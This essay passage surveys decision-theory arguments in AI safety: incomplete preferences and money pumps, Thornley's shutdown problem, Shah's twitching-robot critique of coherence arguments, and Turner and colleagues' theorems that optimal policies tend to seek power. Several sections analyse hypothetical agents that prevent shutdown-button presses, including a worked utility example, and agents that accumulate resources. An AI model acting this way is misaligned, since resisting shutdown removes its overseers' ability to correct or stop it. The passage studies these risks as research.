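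He also showed that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose that half the time, choosing the album would have led to the egg plus a dollar, and the other half, choosing the egg would have led to the album plus a dollar. An agent that picks the egg with probability p misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so a firm preference for either one doesn't reduce missed improvements. The contract can help only if some opportunities are more likely than others.

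### When the agent doesn't know what is coming

Wentworth replied that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. He suspected that Thornley's rule works mainly because small, fully known sequences of choices are a poor model of the world.

Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future trade as a gamble. Suppose an agent has A and can swap it for B, and there is a 50% chance that it will then be able to swap B for A+, the egg plus a dollar. If it would take that second trade, swapping now is a gamble that gives A+ half the time and B the other half. The agent compares this gamble with keeping A and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, Thornley says, neither choice is dominated.

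Another commenter disagreed, arguing that the agent should take the gamble because it will get either something it prefers to A or something it can't compare with A. If it keeps A, it might miss an improvement, and it will never end up with something it prefers to what the gamble would have given it.

The principle behind this leads to circular preferences, as Francis and Gustafsson show with three gambles. The gambles have three equally likely states, and the agent has a preferential gap between B and A, and between B and A+.

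| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

In State 1, the agent prefers the result of Gamble 1 to that of Gamble 2, and in the other two states it can't compare the two results. On the commenter's principle, it should therefore prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and, for the same reason, Gamble 2 to Gamble 3 and Gamble 3 to Gamble 1. These preferences are circular, so an agent that followed the principle to avoid missing improvements could be exploited by a money pump.

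In Thornley's own example, an accountant's job scores 10 for money and 0 for love, and a musician's job scores 0 for money and 10 for love. The agent is unsure how to weigh the two, so it prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher both when love has a weight of 0.6 and money 0.4, and when the weights are reversed. The agent is then offered a gamble with a 90% chance of the musician's job and a 10% chance of an accountant's job with a money score of 11. The gamble's expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. If love has the higher weight, the gamble beats the original accountant's job by 5.84 to 4. If money has the higher weight, it loses by 4.26 to 6. It seems reasonable for the agent to have no preference between the gamble and the original job, even though the gamble can never give it anything it ranks below that job.

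An agent with incomplete preferences may still have to prefer one gamble to another when it can't compare their outcomes. Suppose it can't compare an egg with an album, even when a dollar is added to one of them. One gamble gives it the egg on heads and the album on tails. Another gives it the album and a dollar on heads, and the egg and a dollar on tails. However the coin lands, the agent can't compare what the two gambles give it. But the second gamble gives the same chances of an egg or an album, with a dollar added to each. Stochastic Dominance is the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers. It requires the agent to prefer the second gamble. A competing principle, Statewise Maximality, allows the agent not to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson argue for Stochastic Dominance.

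The argument compares both gambles with a third, which gives B on heads and A on tails. The second gamble is better than the third because on either side of the coin it gives the same item plus a dollar. The remaining step is to show that the agent should be indifferent between the first and third gambles, which differ only in which side of the coin gives which item.

The proof uses an outcome C, such as eating poison, that is worse than both A and B in every way the agent cares about. Nobody should care whether the egg comes on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round, and the same is true of the album and the poison. Transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent ignore states in which two gambles give the same result, then imply that the agent should also be indifferent to swapping A and B between heads and tails. The agent should therefore be indifferent between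 the first and third gambles, so it should prefer the second to the first.

All of this assumes that it can be rational to have incomplete preferences, which Francis and Gustafsson think is far from clear. But if their argument works, it supports part of Wentworth and Lorell's case. The randomized pizza contract replaces a 25% chance of mushroom with a 25% chance of pepperoni and changes nothing else, so Stochastic Dominance requires the pair to prefer it. The argument doesn't show that the pair must complete its preferences to get this improvement, because an agent that can choose between whole plans can pick a plan with those chances directly.

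### A rule for whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops the idea of choosing between plans into a formal theory. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every point it might reach. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit doing so.

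The theory builds on a rule for single choices called Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed. Under Strong Maximality, the agent eliminates every option that it strictly disprefers to another. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's rule for sequences, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts:

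- At each point, the agent considers only the available plans that are acceptable by Strong Maximality.
- Among these, it picks any plan that no other such plan strictly beat at an earlier point.

In the egg and album example, the agent starts with three plans: keep the egg, end with the album, or end with the egg minus a dollar. It eliminates the last because keeping the egg is better, and it may pick either of the others. If it swaps the egg for the album, it can then choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar, which it can't compare. But the egg minus a dollar is worse than keeping the egg, which the agent could have done, so the rule requires it to keep the album.

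Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, given fairly weak conditions on its preferences. They needn't be transitive, only Suzumura consistent, which means that there is no loop of options in which the agent finds each at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Without uncertainty, the result holds both for agents that choose the best-looking plan afresh at each step and for agents that reason backwards from the end. It also holds when chance affects what happens, but for agents that choose afresh it then requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they plan to do afterwards.

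An agent that reasons backwards using Strong Maximality alone can still miss a sure gain, so the rule also needs its second part. In effect, Petersen turned Thornley's policy into a general theorem and showed that it still works under uncertainty about trades, as long as the agent has some probability for each possibility.

### Trammelling

An agent might avoid losses only because its past choices gradually remove its freedom to choose between incomparable options. After enough choices, it would act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern.

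In a reply worked out with Eric Chen, Petersen distinguishes the options an agent may choose from the one it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water in the opposite direction. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Both plans were acceptable at the start, and it picked one arbitrarily.

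This is a conceptual argument, and it fails if the agent encounters possibilities it had never considered. Suppose an agent takes the album over the egg, expecting no further offers, and someone then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Because the agent passed up the egg earlier, it has to refuse the swap or end up with something worse than the egg, even though it can't compare the album with the new offer.

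For cases like this, Petersen proves limits on how much trammelling can occur. If the new possibilities only offer new routes to outcomes that the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. If they include new outcomes, the limit depends on how many groups the outcomes fall into, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent's choice will always stay arbitrary between at least as many outcomes as there are groups. If every outcome were either an egg or an album, plus some amount of money, there would be two groups, and the agent would never have to favour the best egg outcome over the best album outcome or the reverse.

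This guarantee assumes that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. John and David's five toppings don't meet this condition, because the pair can compare mushroom with plain cheese and plain cheese with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy. So the guarantee doesn't cover the example that started the argument unless we leave out the best and worst toppings.

A critic in the comments on the post argued that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens immediately. The critic thought the theorems were about the wrong thing, because safety depends on how the agent behaves and not on which plans were once acceptable to it. Petersen replied that an agent that chose B from a set of A, A+ and B might choose A+ if offered the same set again, so we can't infer that it prefers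 B. The range of acceptable plans still matters, because an agent won't spend resources to get one acceptable plan instead of another. But Petersen agreed that this isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down.

Even if an agent can keep its preferential gaps without losing anything, it may have no reason to keep them. Thornley pointed out that agents' usual reason for protecting their goals from change doesn't apply to gaps. If an agent with a gap between the egg and the album comes to prefer the egg, it will always choose the egg over the album, which is no worse by its old preferences. He called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to want to keep their pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that training.

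Another critic argued that a capable agent with incomplete preferences usually has an equally powerful and often simpler counterpart with complete preferences. Either problem could lead to AI systems with complete preferences, even though neither involves exploitation.

### Why this matters for shutdown

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The formal basis is a theorem that Thorstad (2026) sets out in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. It applies to an agent that can influence whether the button is pressed. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the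 button pressed, it will try to get the button pressed.

For example, suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to staying on and 4 to being shut down. The probability that someone presses the shutdown button is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent the pressing, and 90% if the agent tries to cause it. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 7, trying to prevent the pressing 9.4, and trying to cause it 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent it.

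The theorem doesn't assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. It has six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers higher chances of better lotteries.
- It doesn't care about shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- It reasons backwards from later choices.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button.

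An agent with complete preferences could avoid interfering with the button only if it were exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down, and a small change in utility breaks that indifference. If both have a utility of 10, the agent has no reason to interfere, but if staying on rises to 10.1, preventing the button press is again its best option. A preferential gap can survive such a change. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), Thornley also argued that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one state of the button to the other.

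He proposes that the agent have preferences only between histories of the same length. Given a fixed time until shutdown, it prefers doing well to doing badly. But it has no preference between a short history and a long one, even if the long one is made slightly better. Researchers have since trained agents to behave this way.

An agent may have preferences between gambles even if it has none between their outcomes. In Francis and Gustafsson's example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to compare the first package with either of the others and still prefer it to the gamble, which is worse on average for both money and vacation. Similarly, an agent might have no preference between any two histories of different lengths and still give something up to change the odds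 of a long one. Thornley therefore needs the further condition that the agent doesn't mind shifts of probability between shutdown times.

If preferential gaps led to avoidable losses, as the money pump argument for completeness is meant to show, a capable agent would have a reason to close them. Closing the gap between short and long histories would give it a preference about its own shutdown, and Thornley's theorem predicts that it would then interfere with the shutdown button. Petersen's theorem removes this reason for closing the gap, but it doesn't rule out that training would close it anyway.

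Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. They start by adding a fixed bonus to the utility of following a shutdown instruction. If the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 4, the agent complies when evading shutdown would let it finish two tasks but evades when it could finish three. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and with an infinite bonus the agent couldn't tell a good task from a bad one. They therefore rank options first by whether they comply with the instruction and break ties by how well the agent does its task. An agent that ranks options this way can have complete preferences and still accept shutdown.

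The paper recommends building the ranking into the agent, because the agent would have difficulty learning it from examples of human preferences. If the examples leave out whether the person wanted a shutdown, for instance, the agent will learn to favour whichever state of the button was more common. Absolute priority also causes problems when the agent is uncertain. The paper acknowledges that a strict rule against killing might forbid driving a car, but considers a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid this problem. Even so, an agent slightly unsure whether it had complied would seem to have reason to put any amount of effort into making sure.

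Benavoli and colleagues do think AI safety requires incomplete preferences, but for a different reason. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. People who can't compare two answers but have to pick one may pick differently on different occasions, which makes them look irrational. In the paper's model, a robot that is certain what a person wants, and thinks the person irrational, never defers to their judgment. Letting people say they can't compare the answers removes this problem. The incomplete preferences here are the human's, which the robot has to learn.

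Thorstad doubts that Thornley's theorem shows an AI system about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer staying on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer shutting down. The request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between respecting the request and defying it. Such an agent would violate the last of Thornley's premises.

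Defenders could answer that the theorem concerns agents that don't care about human wishes, which are the ones people would most need to shut down. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument, but says defenders would have to give reasons to expect AI systems to be that indifferent. Thornley argues that it is hard to make agents that always do what we want. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall short of this without being dangerous, as his dog does.

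Thorstad's other objection is that the proposal makes agents less useful. The experimenters trained agents to collect coins in a small grid world, where the agents could press a button to make the game last longer. They rewarded agents for collecting as many coins as possible given the length of the game, and for being equally likely to bring about each length. Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100 coins, while an agent trained to be neutral presses it half the time and averages 50.5. The experimenters' measure of usefulness gives both agents a perfect score because it compares each agent only with the best result for the same length of game. Thorstad notes that the experimenters know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

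Petersen's theorem can't resolve this objection, because invulnerability only means that an agent avoids losses by its own standards. An agent with a preferential gap between the 1-coin game and the 100-coin game doesn't give up anything it prefers by picking the short game. Its developers may see that choice as a serious mistake, and whether they accept such mistakes depends on how likely they think an agent with complete preferences would be to resist shutdown.

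## Whether maximizing expected utility makes an agent goal-directed

Even if all capable AI systems would act as expected utility maximizers, defenders of the coherence argument would need another step to justify a warning about power. They would have to show that such systems are goal-directed, meaning that they consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that this doesn't follow, because every possible way of behaving maximizes some utility function.

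### A utility function for any behaviour

Any policy that picks a definite action at every point maximizes expected utility for some utility function over histories, where a history is the complete record of everything that happens, including the agent's own actions. One such function assigns 1 to each history in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, whatever else happens in the world, and no alternative can do better.

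A robot that only twitches can maximize expected utility without gathering resources or stopping anyone from switching it off. If it could twitch, walk or stand still at each of three time steps, there would be 27 possible sequences of actions. Its utility function gives 1 to three twitches in a row and 0 to the other 26 sequences. If we added actions such as seizing a power station, every sequence that included them would also score 0.

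Shah's other examples were an agent that always takes whichever option is labeled "A" and an agent that acts at random, which maximizes a utility function that values all histories equally. He found it hard to say that such agents have preferences at all, so it makes little sense to talk about exploiting them. They could still be intelligent. The robot, for example, could contain a part that predicts the world very accurately but never use the predictions. Shah agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but he pointed out that this is a fact about people, and theorems about preferences don't include such facts.

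A robot that only twitches differs from one that wants to twitch as much as possible. Suppose the motor burns out after three twitches unless the robot spends the second step repairing it, which makes it last all ten steps. A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible will make the repair, because it can then twitch nine times instead of three. One of Shah's readers noted that such a robot might also want control of resources, to make sure it never breaks down. But the utility function above gives 0 to any history that includes a repair, so the robot it describes keeps twitching until the motor burns out.

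Shah's own version of the function gave the agent 1 point at each step for following the policy. The repair example shows a flaw in this version, because the agent could give up one point to make the repair and then collect many more. Someone who had helped write an earlier paper with the same construction proposed fixing this by giving the agent no points from its first departure from the policy onwards.

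Shah asks us to imagine a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. If capable AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But that universe has no lotteries, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If there are ten outcomes, we could describe the system's choices with a ranked list of ten items instead of 45 pairwise comparisons. The theorem guarantees that this shorter description exists, but it doesn't determine which outcome ranks first.

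Bales shows that even an apparent money pump doesn't reveal a violation of the axioms. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. This looks like a circular preference, but the agent might value a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, in which case it got what it paid for. Grace gives the more familiar case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, and nobody thinks the airline has exploited the traveller.

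Shah made a similar point about the fear that a slightly wrong utility function will lead to catastrophe. Suppose a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which you stub your toe. The worst result of this small error is a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense for utility functions that get a broad concept wrong, such as what makes a human life go well, but these are a small and unusual part of all possible functions.

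### Restricting utility to outcomes

The usual reply is that Shah chose the wrong kind of utility function. If utility depends only on the state of the world, not on how the agent got there, an agent that has paid three pennies to get its apple back has lost three pennies and gained nothing.

John Wentworth proved a small result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). He assumes a deterministic MDP, where the current state and action determine the next state, and only the state at a fixed final time has any value to the agent. If all final states have the same value, every policy is trivially optimal. He proves that some policies are optimal only in that case.

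Suppose a robot can be at a desk, in a library or in a garage, and can move between any two of these in one step or stay where it is. Consider the policy of always staying put. A robot that starts at the desk could have moved to the library, so if staying is optimal, the desk must be at least as valuable as the library. The same reasoning for a robot that starts in the library makes the library at least as valuable as the desk, so the two have equal value. This holds for every pair, so the policy maximizes only a trivial utility function over where the robot ends up, one that values all three places equally.

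Suppose the policy instead sends a robot in the garage to the library, while robots in the other two places still stay put. The desk and the library must still be equally valuable, but the garage can be worth less. The policy is optimal if the desk and library are worth 1 and the garage 0, so it isn't one of Wentworth's trivial policies.

The general proof works the same way. If a policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another, even though both are available each time, it can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable at that point. The final states it reaches from A and from B must then also have equal value. If a chain of these equalities connects every final state, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise, we can group the final states, rank the groups by the policy's choices, and use the ranks as values that make the policy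 optimal.

Wentworth considers it an advantage that the theorem doesn't involve trades or adversaries, because critics often object that nobody will try to run a money pump on a real system. He also expects the theorem to extend to nearly optimal agents. For example, if staying put always gets within 0.1 of the best possible value, the values of the three places differ by at most 0.1. But the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about which state it is in, as any real system would be.

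Wentworth described the ban on earlier rewards as "load-bearing". If the robot also got 1 point for each step it stayed put, staying put would be optimal again, and with enough freedom to choose such rewards we can make any policy optimal. He concluded that coherence is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specific things, usually far in time from its decisions. He thought people who object that anything can count as a utility maximizer have usually missed this, though he made an exception for Shah.

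Restricting utility functions to momentary states adds a premise about what the agent cares about, and the premise isn't always natural. One critic gave the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single moment can't settle whether the author succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be lost or false. A utility function over momentary states therefore can't express this goal. A utility function over whole histories can, but it can also express the goal of twitching.

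Shah accepted that there may be good reasons to expect AI systems to care about states of the world. People will want systems that get things done, for example. But he pointed out that any such reason is already an argument for goal-directed AI, one that doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Pressure towards goal-directedness

Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, but argues that we need to know which behaviour is likely. Even if every behaviour has a nonzero probability, coherence could make some kinds much more common than others.

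She also distinguishes between behaviour that an observer can explain as coherent and an agent that is coherent. Suppose that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, has real preferences and beliefs that produce the twitching. If Alex doesn't want that exact series of twitches, and can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so, even though an observer could invent a utility function under which every twitch is optimal.

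Her more realistic example is Assistant-Bot, which buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that Assistant-Bot likes agreeing to things. But if it really wants its user to have a membership, a better membership, and more money, and weighs these wants differently in each comparison, then it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

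This depends on an agent having preferences that are distinct from its behaviour. To show that the idea makes sense, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is enjoying sitting in the car. The second couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the other choose. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

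If an agent reforms its preferences, Grace expects it to end up much like it was before, but with less conflict. An agent that will swap a red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin or to make one particular sequence of swaps. It will also waste less and so pursue what it already wanted more effectively, just as a company that rotates between three chief executives with different strategies would get more done under any one of them. Grace concludes that reform tends to make agents more goal-directed and rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

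Grace doesn't claim that this settles what preferences an agent ends up with. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might have a reason to change it, if the owner would never give thirteen blue balls for a red ball. The outcome also depends on the agent's preferences and on how it detects and resolves conflicts between them. Grace's conclusion rests largely on her expectation that AI systems will start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks. Such an agent is somewhat goal-directed before coherence has any effect.

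Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, people persistently violate expected utility theory. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page written mainly by Grace, gives roughly four conditions for the pressure to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the problem, which may be a hidden relationship between many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to the loss by changing its preferences, instead of concluding that losing money must be good because each trade was good. And it must be able to alter its preferences. According to the page, the pressure may often be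 too weak to matter.

One critic thought that a better probabilistic argument for coherence wouldn't help, because the concept of expected utility maximization people were using applies to any agent. Grace's notion of internal preferences would narrow the concept, but she concedes that it isn't clear which parts of a creature's workings count as preferences. This makes it difficult to test whether a given AI system is under this kind of pressure.

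### What avoiding exploitation costs

In his original argument, Omohundro assumed that capable systems would remove whatever makes them exploitable. Bales concludes that becoming fully immune to exploitation probably wouldn't be worth the effort.

On the benefits, he builds on Bostrom's point that incoherence does little harm if nobody exploits it. An exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to do it. If the flaw concerns trades in a rare mineral, the exploiter needs access to the mineral. If exploitation would cost the agent $1,000 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening, the agent should spend no more than a penny on fixing the flaw. Perfectly coherent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats or better-informed investors, so anyone determined to take advantage of it can use another method.

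An agent can also lose money without an adversary, if events happen to present it with the wrong sequence of choices. This is close to Wentworth's point that the world constantly presents us with choices. Bales accepts this but thinks it justifies fixing only the flaws likely to matter in the normal course of events.

Making a system's preferences coherent may have considerable drawbacks. The same effort could instead make the system better at, say, financial reasoning. And if the system is building a successor, it may not want the successor to be coherent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to drop one of these, perhaps by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which its builder regards as paying to make things worse.

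Bales also gives some evidence from institutions and animals, which he calls "far from decisive". Companies face intense competition, yet their boards often decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies keep using majority votes, presumably because these cycles are rarely exploited or voting has other benefits. Many nonhuman animals seem to come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do, perhaps because more complicated preferences can be inconsistent in more ways.

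Violating the continuity axiom doesn't expose an agent to exploitation. Such an agent might pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of something terrible, and the same to escape a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the agent gets a reduction in risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks a system designed to promote wellbeing might well behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

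He ends up with the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards approximating agents that can't be exploited, particularly in situations they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious danger. That seems a reasonable reading of the evidence and is close to Grace's position. It wouldn't support confident predictions about how a system will behave in unusual circumstances, such as an opportunity to take power.

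### Exact maximization may be too hard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add the more fundamental obstacle that exact maximization requires too much computation for most utility functions. They rely on a 2022 result by Camara about which utility functions an agent can maximize in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. An agent can do this for certain simple classes of function, but for a large class of others, no practical procedure makes choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximize the function.

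The form of the utility function affects how hard it is to maximize. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to carry out each of 50 projects. If the value of each project doesn't depend on the others, the agent can make 50 separate decisions. If every combination of projects can have its own value, there are about 1.1 quadrillion combinations to compare. The agent can then settle for approximate maximization, but its choices may violate the axioms. Or it can keep its choices consistent by following a simpler utility function, and do badly according to the original one.

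Bales doesn't regard this as decisive. An agent can make the calculation manageable by describing the world more coarsely, or by acting as a maximizer only in the situations it is most likely to face. Expected utility theory may then still model its behaviour well, just as a frictionless plane is a good model of a polished one. How well depends on how rough the approximation is, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think many deployed systems, such as deep reinforcement learning agents, are too approximate to be fully analysed with the theory.

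Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, even without these computational limits, coherence alone would reveal very little about an AI system's goals or how it would pursue them, since an "agent" that does nothing also maximizes some utility function. They recommend studying how particular training methods work or which systems are likely to succeed economically, instead of starting from expected utility.

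### Which restrictions would help

To make the coherence argument informative, its defenders have to limit the utility functions that an AI system might have and justify that limit. Wentworth limits them to functions of distant outcomes. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that a maximizer with such a utility function could well be frightening, but asked why we should expect people building a superintelligence to end up with one.

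One possible answer, which Bales suggests, is that AI systems may have fairly simple utility functions, either because these are easier to compute or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. No real system could contain a function that scores every possible history separately, because the table would be larger than the physical universe. Shah himself expected that a system that explicitly represents and maximizes its utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be simple. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound, but thought that a system will seem goal-directed whenever it's a good idea to model it as an expected utility maximizer.

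Simplicity isn't enough by itself, though. "Score 1 for twitching at every step" is a very short utility function, and a robot needs only a motor and a timer to maximize it. We have to combine simplicity with Wentworth's condition, or something like it, to exclude the twitching robot.

Whether an agent has a use for survival and resources also depends on the scope of its utility function. Bales calls a utility function broadly scoped if it covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy, such as one that gives 1 for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. An agent with this function would have a use for survival and resources, so Bostrom's argument would apply again. An agent that only wants to win the current game before noon also cares about an outcome, but it has much less use for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that many existing systems,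 such as theorem provers and robot vacuums, behave at most as if they had local, time-limited utility functions, which give them no reason to keep running after the task ends.

The most direct defence of a restriction appeals to training. A defender of the coherence argument argued in reply to Shah that if developers use reinforcement learning and grade a system on later results, training will penalize strategies that go round in circles. A system could in principle have an overwhelming desire for a history full of circular trades, but this kind of training would eliminate that desire. Another participant replied that this argument is valid and shows exactly what was missing. The case for danger needs a reason why the system cares about outcomes, and an argument that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will seek power. The first part can come from facts about training, but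 not from theorems about consistent preferences.

This defence seems the strongest, because it relies on something developers do and researchers can study. It also makes the conclusion depend on the details of training. Grading a system on the result of a ten-minute task puts pressure on it to care about that result, but we need a further argument to show that it will care about anything beyond that.

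We would also need to know something about the system's beliefs. Suppose we know that an agent wants only to stay dry, and it leaves its umbrella at home on a cloudy morning. If it could have any beliefs, we can explain this by saying it was certain the sky would clear. Bales proposes assuming that the probabilities advanced systems assign will roughly match the evidence, which is more plausible for a capable system than any particular assumption about its goals.

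Once we have all these premises, it's unclear how much the expected utility model adds. Bales raises the possibility that the important questions are whether AI systems will be broadly goal-directed and good at choosing means to their ends, and which goals they will have, even if their choices don't fit the model exactly. He would still keep the model as one source of evidence, alongside game theory and less formal accounts of goals.

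## Theorems about power in Markov decision processes

The twitching robot was hard to exclude because a utility function over whole histories can make any behaviour optimal. Other theorems attach rewards to states of the world, much as Wentworth did, and show which actions are best for most ways of assigning those rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Rohin Shah, who invented the twitching robot, is a co-author.

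Turner and colleagues argued that an AI's tendency to seek power can come from its environment, whereas some critics had dismissed the fear of power-seeking AI as a projection of human instincts onto machines. In many environments, more reward assignments favour keeping options open than favour closing them off. They used optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, but trained systems may not behave like optimal policies.

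### Options as lists of visits

Consider again the robot that can switch itself off at its desk, or walk to the corridor and then stay in the library or the garage. To describe its options without mentioning rewards, we can count how often each policy visits each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. The resulting list is the policy's discounted visit distribution. At γ = 0.9, the robot has three:

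| Policy | Desk | Off | Corridor | Library | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the library | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Go to the garage | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 |

To get the value of a policy, we multiply each entry by the reward for that state and add the results. With the earlier rewards of 1 for being off and 2 for the library, this again gives 9 and 16.2.

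The set of visit distributions available from a state formally represents the agent's options there. The theorems can ignore any visit distribution that is never the single best one, whatever the rewards and discount rate. For example, if a door connected the library and the garage, the robot could alternate between them, but it would never do better that way than by staying in whichever room had the higher reward.

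### A number for power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Each reward function is one possible goal, so their first idea was to average the best achievable value over many reward functions. That average has two flaws. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't influence, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The final definition corrects both:

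POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution. The factor in front turns a discounted total into something like a reward per time step. The capitals distinguish this quantity from power in the ordinary sense.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once the robot is off, it gets the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. From the corridor it can pick the better of two rooms, so its POWER there is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such random numbers. Walking to the corridor seeks more POWER than switching off because it leads to a state with more POWER. As γ approaches 1, the robot at the desk can effectively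 choose the best of three places to stay, so its POWER approaches 3/4.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that being off had a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the off state would have a POWER of 1 and the corridor 0.

The definition also assumes that the agent will find the best policy for any goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues sketch a version of POWER based on the best policies that an agent actually knows. In their example, one branch leads to two easily reached end states and the other to three, two of which each require finding one particular action among an astronomical number. The second branch has more POWER, but an agent that hasn't found those actions is better off in the first.

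### Counting reassigned rewards

Any state can have high POWER under some distribution, so Turner and colleagues needed a claim that doesn't depend on choosing a particular distribution. They take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. If the function gives 1 to the off state and 0 to the other four, there are five versions, each giving 1 to a different state. They call this collection the function's orbit.

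They then say that one action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if every orbit contains at least as many versions that favour the first action as versions that favour the second. Tarsney later used a similar method of counting permutations outside MDPs. The same definition covers probability distributions over reward functions, which represent someone's uncertainty about an agent's goal. If a distribution treats all states alike, as the random numbers above did, reassigning the rewards doesn't change it, so whatever holds for most of its orbit holds for the distribution itself.

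"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech because it allows an exact tie. For each theorem, Turner and colleagues give a further condition under which the reverse claim fails, which means that in at least one orbit the first action is favored strictly more often than the second.

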